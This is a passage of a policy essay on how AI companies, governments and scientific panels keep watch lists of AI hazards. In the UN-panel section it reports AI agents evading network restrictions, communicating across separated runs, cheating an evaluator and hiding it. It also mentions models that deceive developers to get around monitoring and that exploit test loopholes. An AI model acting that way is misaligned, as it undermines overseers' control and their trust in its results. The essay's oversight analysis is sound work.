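| Measurable | Partly. Researchers can measure how a conversation changes opinions, but not how closely this follows deaths or economic damage |
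| Severe | Only if it leads to deaths, injuries or losses on the required scale. A stolen election doesn't count by itself |
| Net new | Arguably. Propaganda is old, but a personal conversation with each of ten million voters was unaffordable in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not. Opinions tend to change slowly, and can change back |

The severity criterion is the main reason for excluding manipulation, and it is partly a value judgement, so more persuasion experiments couldn't settle the question. Someone who thinks an unfair election is itself a severe harm would reach a different answer from the same evidence.

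In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the top tier to the research tier, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. So nuclear weapons, which are clearly a severe hazard but hard to measure, stayed on the list, while manipulation, which OpenAI didn't consider severe enough, was dropped altogether. The research tier is open to anything that might "contribute to" severe harm, and manipulation seems to qualify. Moving it there would have kept it under regular review by the Safety Advisory Group with little extra work.

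In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google says that research on this risk is at an early stage and that it may change the level considerably.

Google also recognises that manipulation does its harm slowly and that society can defend itself. It uses these facts to argue against very expensive security for models that pose this risk, but keeps manipulation on its list of hazards. OpenAI uses much the same facts, in its fifth criterion, to decide whether to list a hazard. Google's approach is better because both facts could change. If AI companions came to influence millions of people every day, manipulation might work a lot faster, and Google would only have to revise its recommended safeguards because manipulation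 would already be on its list.

Google's framework also has a gap on manipulation. It sets a critical level but no tracked level, so apart from any alert threshold, it doesn't require Google to reduce the risk until a model could cause severe harm. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching three levels, but none of them was for manipulation.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). With it, OpenAI again has a framework that covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says is still the foundation of its approach, leaves manipulation out, so whether OpenAI "tracks" manipulation depends on which framework is meant.

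### Should a hazard have to be measurable?

OpenAI's second criterion is useful because a threshold without a test isn't binding. A company can always say that its model hasn't reached it. Google's manipulation level has this weakness, since Google's staff have to judge whether a change in beliefs would "reasonably" result in severe harm.

But the criterion can also exclude the hazards that most need attention. As in the earlier worked example, acting immediately on an unlikely hazard can be best if nobody can monitor it well. The lack of a good measure can therefore be a reason for earlier safeguards, but a rule that reserves safeguards for measurable hazards makes it a reason to withhold them. Some hazards are still too unlikely to justify early safeguards, and companies seldom know the probability.

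A company may also end up measuring whatever is easiest. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Its other, stronger reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers. Such a test could still miss a model that is unusually good at weapons research but mediocre at AI research.

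Measurement of a hazard can improve after a company lists it. Google listed manipulation when the science was still at an early stage. By March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had reported studying manipulation and using the resulting tests on its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The October report on Argon has about 11 pages on whether the model reached the critical level for manipulation, and a section on testing by outsiders. Google might have done this research anyway, but listing manipulation in its framework meant that someone had to produce a result for each major model.

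A company should have a way to measure a hazard before it sets a trigger for it, but it shouldn't need one to list the hazard or pay for research on it. OpenAI's research tier mostly follows this principle, though it would be stronger if each entry also had a named owner and a deadline for developing a test.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A framework also needs a way to find new hazards. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process.

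Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way of identifying unknown risks, which was one of the three most serious gaps. The other two were the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and the lack of thresholds for pausing development.

These scores rate documents, and a company can ignore a good framework or do more than it has written down. Google and Anthropic have also revised their frameworks since. But Google's still has the gap, saying only that the company continues to assess whether other kinds of risk might arise. OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts and the US government. Neither company's framework explains how it searches for such risks or how often. The conservation scientists' annual horizon scan would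 be easy and cheap to copy.

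## What laws and government standards require

AI companies write their own frameworks and can drop a hazard or deadline from them at will. Governments have begun to add requirements. Some list the harms a developer must assess, while others require someone to search for harms that no rule lists. The second kind matters more for a watch list because legislators seldom write disputed hazards into law.

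### Risks that nobody can measure yet

The main American standard is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes, and organisations can choose which to pursue. Three of them are about tracking:

- **Measure 3.1:** the organisation has the methods, staff and records to regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emerging risks.
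- **Measure 3.2:** it considers ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques or that have no metrics yet.
- **Measure 3.3:** users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against a system's results, and the organisation uses their reports when it evaluates the system.

Measure 3.2 is the closest of the three to a rule about watch lists, but a company can satisfy it by considering whether to track a risk and deciding not to. Under Measure 1.1, the company should also document any risk that it won't or can't measure. The framework lets each organisation decide how often to review its risks. NIST is now revising the framework, so the wording may change.

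Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a stricter version for developers of general-purpose models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum expectation that developers track important risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". One of its examples is a model trained towards the wrong objective. In practice, developers need a risk register, a table with a row for every risk they have identified, including those they cannot measure.

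Suppose a developer suspects that its model behaves well only during tests. Under Measure 1.1 alone, the developer could record the risk as "cannot be measured" and never look at it again. Barrett and colleagues want developers to revisit the tracking step, along with the other minimum steps, whenever they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release. The developer would then reconsider the risk before each of these decisions, though nobody outside the company checks that it does.

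### The EU's named and unnamed risks

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could affect the whole EU market and spread widely. The law presumes that a model counts as one of these models if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

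The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the legal duty applies to every developer of such a model.

The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to search for others, in three steps:

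1. List the ways the model could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Sources include incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts and information from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.
2. Analyse each candidate, including how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. Decide which candidates are systemic risks, and assess those alongside the four named ones.

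The Code's examples for the first step include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and "non-human welfare". The last could cover AI welfare, though the drafters may have meant only animals.

Developers go through this process before releasing a model and before any major update, and must keep reducing the risks until all of them are acceptable. They also review their whole framework at least once a year. For each of the four named risks, a developer has to define measurable tiers. For a risk it found itself, it can use other criteria if tiers don't suit. Unlike OpenAI's top tier, this option allows for hazards that have no good test, but it also makes a vague standard easier to defend.

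Each systemic risk also needs people responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that the management works. A developer doesn't have to assign any of these jobs for a candidate risk it rejects at the third step. The Code has no tier for hazards that aren't systemic yet, so a developer will reconsider a rejected candidate only if somebody thinks of it again.

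### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). People with inside knowledge of a developer can report concerns anonymously. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

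Developers must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said that reports were arriving but that her staff lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Regulators need such counts to tell whether a hazard is growing.

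Some EU lawmakers and the European Commission also disagree about whether the law covers incidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Four members of the European Parliament say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission says it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both views and an AI Office staff of about 125. If the lawmakers are right, the AI Office has no clear power over the stage when some of the earliest warning signs appear.

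### Adding to the EU's lists of uses

The AI Act also has one list of banned AI practices and another of high-risk AI uses. The high-risk uses fall into eight areas, such as education, employment and policing, and carry duties like human oversight and record-keeping. The Commission must consider each year whether either list needs to change.

The Commission can add a high-risk use without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as dangerous as those already listed. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The Commission must report by August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether one is needed.

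New bans also need legislation. In January 2026 there was an outcry over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had been making sexualised images of real people at users' request. EU legislators responded by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They took effect about eleven months after the outcry, which is fast for the EU, partly because legislators could add them to a bill already before them.

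The same bill postponed the duties for high-risk uses in the eight areas to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to August 2028. If the Commission added a high-risk use now, it would have little effect for a year.

### Qualified alerts

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of 60 outside experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which suits a risk that experts still dispute. But the alert has to concern a particular model and give its developer's contact details, so the panel would struggle to use one for a harm that arises when many companies' AI agents interact.

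The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for the panel's alerts. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, and 31 of the 60 must vote to send it. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to use its powers or close the alert. A third of the panel can ask the AI Office to request a developer's documents if members need them for their work.

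The procedure has some weaknesses. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. Panel members receive pay only for work the AI Office requests, so they prepare their own alerts unpaid. The list of documents that must be public doesn't expressly include alerts, so the panel could send one and the AI Office could close it without outsiders knowing.

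The Commission had announced no qualified alerts by late November 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had originally planned to rely on them from August 2025, during the year before its own powers began. But it appointed the panel that sends them only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those 12 months.

The panel has been useful in less formal ways. It held a special meeting on loss of control in October and contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. It didn't need to issue an alert about those incidents, because the AI Office was already investigating them. An alert would be more valuable for a risk the office had overlooked. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) expected the experts to monitor risks that are "not yet apparent". At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed the Code's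 four named risks, evaluation methods, and "socio-technical risks", according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Members can propose other topics.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal model use, normally every three months.

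SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with a fixed list. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also has to involve one of three things:

- a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a model that carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
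- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category is the most useful for a watch list because developers can report it before any harm occurs. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

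By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The law doesn't require anyone to review which harms it covers. The legislature would have to make any changes to the companies or harms covered.

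Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports and can write regulations, so New York may be able to adjust its reporting rules without waiting for its legislature.

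### Britain's two bodies

Britain relies on government bodies instead of a law on advanced AI. The Central AI Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, identifies and monitors AI risks across government and keeps a register of them. The register is the closest thing any of these governments has to an official watch list of AI hazards. But it isn't public, so outsiders can't see which hazards it lists, who is responsible for them or whether their assessments have changed.

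The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, but no test score obliges a minister to act. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, compares models over several years. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Trends like this are useful for tracking a disputed risk because people who doubt that the danger is near can still accept the figures.

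### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who looks | How often | Powers | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Any organisation that chooses to | Its own choice | None | Its own choice |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Before release and major updates; yearly review of the framework | AI Office can demand information, test models and fine developers | Developer reduces the risk until it is acceptable |
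| EU lists of uses | European Commission | Yearly; new areas every four years | Can add high-risk uses in existing areas | New duties, or a proposal for a law |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Whenever a majority agrees | Can ask the AI Office to request documents | AI Office acts or closes the alert, normally within two weeks |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Yearly review; summaries about every three months | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
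| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers | Yearly review | Penalties and regulations | Incident report within 72 hours |
| UK Central AI Risk Function | Civil servants | No public schedule | None of its own | Advice within government |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its researchers | As models become available | Tests by agreement | Published trends and advice |

### A hazard nobody has named

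The health ministry's entry on purchasing agents shows how differently these rules treat a new hazard. Suppose the ministry's simulations begin to show that the agents do turn small medicine shortages into large ones.

Under California's law, a developer wouldn't have to assess this hazard even if it could kill hundreds of people. The agents order medicines as hospitals told them to, so they aren't helping with a weapon, committing a crime or evading control. Only the legislature could change this, even if the evidence improved, and it would probably act only after a serious shortage.

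Under the EU's Code, a competent search should find the hazard, because public health is the first type of harm on the list. But the developer might then fairly read the definition of systemic risk as excluding it, since much cheaper models can place orders too and the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. Nobody would have to assess the hazard again, even though the only assessment came from a company with an interest in finding nothing.

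The EU's other routes aren't much better. Ordering hospital supplies doesn't fit easily into any of the eight high-risk areas, so the Commission probably couldn't add it without a new law. The scientific panel could send an alert if most of the agents ran on one or two models that the panel could name. Otherwise, the hazard would be tracked only if a hospital chose to follow NIST's framework and recorded the hazard in its own register.

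### Fixed lists or open ones

The best argument for a fixed list is legal certainty. A company that could be fined 3% of its turnover ought to know in advance what it has to do. A fixed list is also easier to enforce. An official can check in an afternoon whether a report covers four named risks. To show that a company searched badly, the official has to prove that a good search would have found the hazard, which is hard to do until the harm has happened.

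Naming a risk also seems to get companies to cover it. If the Code had only required companies to search for risks, OpenAI might have left manipulation out of its compliance framework, as it did with its Preparedness Framework.

The amount of work involved is a weaker argument, because a search doesn't require a full assessment of every risk it finds. If a full assessment takes five people three months, assessing four risks takes five person-years, and assessing all 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository would take 30. But a horizon scan like the conservation scientists' can narrow a long list with little work.

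The case for open lists is that fixed ones go out of date. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* praises the AI Act for regulating by risk and objective instead of by a fixed list of technologies, so that it stays relevant as AI improves. That description fits the duty to assess systemic risks much better than it fits the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Fixed lists also draw money and staff towards the hazards they name. Judging by SaferAI's review of company frameworks, few developers will look systematically for other hazards unless a rule requires it.

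A rule may not be enough, because regulators depend on what developers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders that makes this complaint about the Act's most demanding duties. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims. A duty to search for risks can also discourage honest searching, because staff have good reason not to look very hard if their company must reduce every risk it finds and a court might later read its notes.

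Using both kinds of list therefore makes sense, with different duties for each. Heavy duties, such as holding back a model, should apply only to risks on a short fixed list. Risks found through an open search should go on a watch list with light duties, so that companies lose little by being thorough. Somebody also has to decide, by a set date, whether each watch-list entry moves to the fixed list.

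The EU comes closest to this arrangement but lacks the last part. Before releasing a model, developers already send the AI Office a report that describes how they identified systemic risks, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office could keep its own list of the risks they considered and rejected, with their reasons. If four developers had each dismissed medicine shortages as someone else's responsibility, the AI Office would be the first to notice. It could then ask all four to reconsider, and signatories to the code must take information from the AI Office into account when they compile their next lists.

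## Scientific panels and proposals for a dedicated body

Even if the AI Office kept a list of rejected risks, the list would include only those that developers in its own market had thought of. Two international panels of scientists look more widely. Both publish regular assessments, but neither keeps a watch list with owners and triggers. Governments and companies have proposed new bodies that could do more.

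### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, writes it. According to the 2026 edition, companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and an international advisory panel comment on a full draft. The countries that nominated panel members include China but not the United States. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, so no government can veto a finding.

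The contributors include people who argue with each other in public. Bommasani and Casper, who disagree about how much evidence a rule needs, are in the writing group. Kapoor is also in the group, and Narayanan is a senior adviser. The contributors acknowledge that they differ on some points, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Between editions, the team publishes shorter Key Updates. In the first update, from October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

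The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025. If the third appears in February 2027, that evidence will be at least 14 months old by then. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete tasks four to 11 times as long after 14 months.

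The status of several risks changed between the two editions:

| Risk | Change in the 2026 edition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | More evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks | New evidence |
| Biological weapons | More concern about help for novices | Companies' tests could not rule it out |
| Loss of control | Current systems still lack the necessary abilities, but more of them recognise tests and exploit loopholes | New evidence |
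| Bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright | No longer covered | Narrower scope |

Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*). Asked at a conference what had changed most, he named AI agents that work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

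The last row of the table is a different kind of change. The team dropped those four risks because it wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and expected other groups, including the UN's panel, to cover the rest. It announced the change, but a government that used the series as its watch list would still have lost four entries even though no one had decided that the risks had shrunk.

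The choice of experts also affects what a panel notices. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the first edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk. Its author, Roel Dobbe, was one of the second edition's informal reviewers.

### The UN's panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At least two other members also advise on the safety report.

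The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without recommending policies. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, so a watch list based on the panel's work would need another source for military uses. UN officials support the panel but don't review or approve its findings. When the UN invited applications in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel as the world's "early warning system and evidence engine", according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

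Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains, from economics to human rights. It also lists seven areas in which the members can't yet draw confident conclusions, which is the closest that either panel comes to a watch list. One is the use of AI by terrorists or other private groups to make biological or chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but the members consider the extent of the risk poorly understood. The entry has no owner, indicator or review date. The panel's next annual report is due before a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the page for its *Preliminary Report*.

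The members handle conflicting evidence unevenly. On jobs, they cite an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. They conclude that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but a fall among young workers in certain occupations could also be hidden in broader figures.

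On elections, they write that "some experts" link recent cases to AI-enabled interference while others dispute the link. Readers can't tell from this how many experts are on each side or what would settle the disagreement.

### Observation and extrapolation

On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the Hugging Face break-in. The brief's sources include disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. About 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

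The panel separates what the incident shows from what might happen later. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that this uncertainty isn't evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A watch list needs a third category between the two, for explanations:

| Type of claim | Example |
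|---|---|
| Observation | Agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it |
| Explanation | The agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, and current training methods can produce such goals |
| Extrapolation | More capable agents could do the same in ways that people can't stop |

Much of the dispute is about how to explain the observations. The press release itself first describes a simpler lesson, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and then raises the more serious worry about training. Someone who accepts every observation could still think that better network security would solve most of the problem.

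The two panels also define loss of control differently, although Bengio helps lead both. The safety report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN brief defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The break-in doesn't meet the first definition, because people stopped it, but it may have met the second while it lasted. A trigger tied to "loss of control" could therefore fire under one definition and not the other.

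Careful distinctions can also get lost in publicity. The press release includes the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Common Dreams used the last word in its headline, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

On the day of the launch, a reporter asked panel members about a former Anthropic employee's statement that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Joëlle Barral, a member who works for Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of the world or as nothing much. Bengio wanted a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, and separated what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against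 ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

These members differed in emphasis, but they publicly disagreed more with the language of people outside the panel than with one another. None of them defended the apocalyptic statements. But avoiding frightening language doesn't help a government judge how large the risk is, and Bengio said that experts still disagree about that.

### Can a consensus panel track a contested risk?

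A panel that publishes only what its members agree on will tend to leave out contested claims. If a sentence needs the approval of all 40 members, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting, it will be approved only 13% of the time. Allowing up to four objections raises that to 95%. But if each member has a 25% chance of objecting, as might happen with a contested risk, the sentence will be approved less than 2% of the time, even with four objections allowed. A looser rule therefore helps claims that few members dispute, but does little for the contested risks that a watch list is meant to track.

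Under the UN panel's rule, no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". They can also agree on wording that hides their differences. The July report says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could both sign a sentence like that, so a government can't use it to decide whether to move the hazard to another tier.

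Climate science offers a longer record. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and three co-authors argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and scepticism, and so demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. One example is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would flow much faster, because scientists couldn't agree on how to model it. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a reader who saw only the range could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case.

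AI panels may not have the same tendency. The experts' low forecasts for AI in mathematics, described earlier, fit the pattern, but people who fear AI may be more likely to study its risks, and several prominent ones have built their reputations on warnings. Nobody has yet compared enough of the panels' findings with later events to know which tendency is stronger.

The argument for consensus is that agreement gives a report authority. A government can dismiss one worried scientist much more easily than 40 from 37 countries, including two Americans and two Chinese. Naomi Oreskes, one of Brysse's co-authors, had herself shown the value of consensus in 2004, when she reported that none of 928 abstracts on climate change rejected the view that human activity was warming the planet. Her finding undercut politicians who claimed that scientists were divided.

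Including weak claims can also weaken trust in the strong ones. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. When the error became widely known in 2010, critics used it to attack the whole assessment, although its main conclusions did not depend on the error.

Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different parts of a report. A unanimous finding helps a government that needs to know whether agents broke out of a test environment, but a government deciding what to watch next benefits more from knowing where the members disagree.

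### Confidence ratings and recorded dissent

The IPCC's confidence ratings, described earlier, let a panel publish a poorly supported claim without presenting it as a well-supported one. The IPCC eventually did this with sea level in its 2021 assessment, giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. City planners could then prepare for the likely range and still check whether a new power station would survive the worse case.

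Neither AI panel attaches confidence ratings of this kind to its findings. In its September brief, the UN panel could have given, for example, high confidence to its account of what the agents did, medium confidence to the explanation and low confidence to a particular extrapolation. Debating such ratings would have forced the members to say where they disagreed.

Recorded dissent keeps the minority's reasons, which are lost when a rating reduces several opinions to one word. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the *Challenger* disaster, added a personal appendix to its report. He noted that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A compromise at the geometric mean of the two estimates, about one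 in 3,000, would have greatly understated the risk, and nobody believed that figure.

Dissent can also manufacture doubt. An AI company's employee on a panel might object to every finding that could lead to regulation. Requiring dissenters to declare their employers, give their reasons and say what evidence would change their minds would help. A bare vote count would be less useful, since few of the UN panel's 40 members are specialists in any one risk. The MIT survey let experts rate only the risks they knew about, and a panel could do the same.

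These remedies suit disputes about facts. A panel can't assign a confidence level to a value judgment, such as whether an unfair election is as bad as a thousand deaths. But both remedies fit the UN panel's mandate, which already requires it to document disagreements, so the panel could adopt them without a new resolution.

### Who should keep the list?

Five kinds of organisation could keep a watch list of AI hazards. The ratings below are rough judgements:

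| Host | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Power to compel a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Full for its own models, poor for rivals' | Low | Days | High | Only over its own products |
| Industry body | Whatever members share | Low to medium | Weeks or months | High | Weak, unless the law requires membership |
| Regulator | Can demand it | High from companies, lower from politicians | Months or years | Often too few specialists | High |
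| Safety institute | By agreement with developers | Medium to high | Weeks or months | High | None |
| Independent panel | Mostly published material | High, with some members employed by companies | Months | Broad | None |

Among the organizations that could track these risks, those with the easiest access to evidence have the most to lose from what it shows. OpenAI could see its agents' activity long before any outsider and had listed the right hazard, but it also decided what action the listing required. The UN panel had no product to protect, but its brief came about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident and relied partly on the two companies' own accounts.

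A regulator can avoid this trade-off because it can demand evidence without having developed the model. But it may become cautious about adding entries to its list, because its officials would have to act on them and defend those actions in court. The EPA's candidate list suggests another danger, which is that officials can leave an entry on the list for decades without making a decision about it.

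A safety institute is the most natural place for technical measurements. The British institute's trend figures on self-copying are already better suited to repeated review than most of what the panels publish. But a developer that dislikes an institute's findings can stop sharing its models with it.

The UN panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, so any national host would miss some. Some evidence also lies outside the AI industry. Only wholesalers and hospitals could tell the health ministry that medicine orders were rising sharply, and none of the five hosts would normally ask them. Whoever keeps the list needs a way for people outside the industry to report what they notice.

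### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the most capable AI models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, bases the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

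The new body would work like this:

1. It sets benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class".
2. Developers of such models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
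4. It updates the tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replaces those that have become too easy.
5. Once the process has proved itself, passing becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if it judged one necessary. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea.

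This body would have the access and funding to host a watch list, since it would see models before the public did and could afford to hire people who understand them. Quarterly updates would also be much more frequent than either panel's annual report. The body's independence is less certain. Brokers must pay FINRA to stay in business, but in the voluntary stage an AI company could withdraw both its models and its money. Hassabis also expects the body to draw on the companies' advice for its first tests and write its own secret tests later.

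However, the quarterly updates are to the tests, not to a list of hazards. Hassabis wants the framework to adapt to the biggest risks "as they are identified", but he doesn't say who would look for them. The framework would have no place to record a hazard that has no test, such as a gradual loss of human control. The body could fix this with little extra work by also reviewing a list of such hazards every quarter and requiring only that they be researched.

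Two weeks before the essay, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responded to a similar offer from AI executives to the leaders of the G7 group of large economies. It recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. Both conditions would improve Hassabis's plan, although his fifth step already partly meets the second.

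### A global framework

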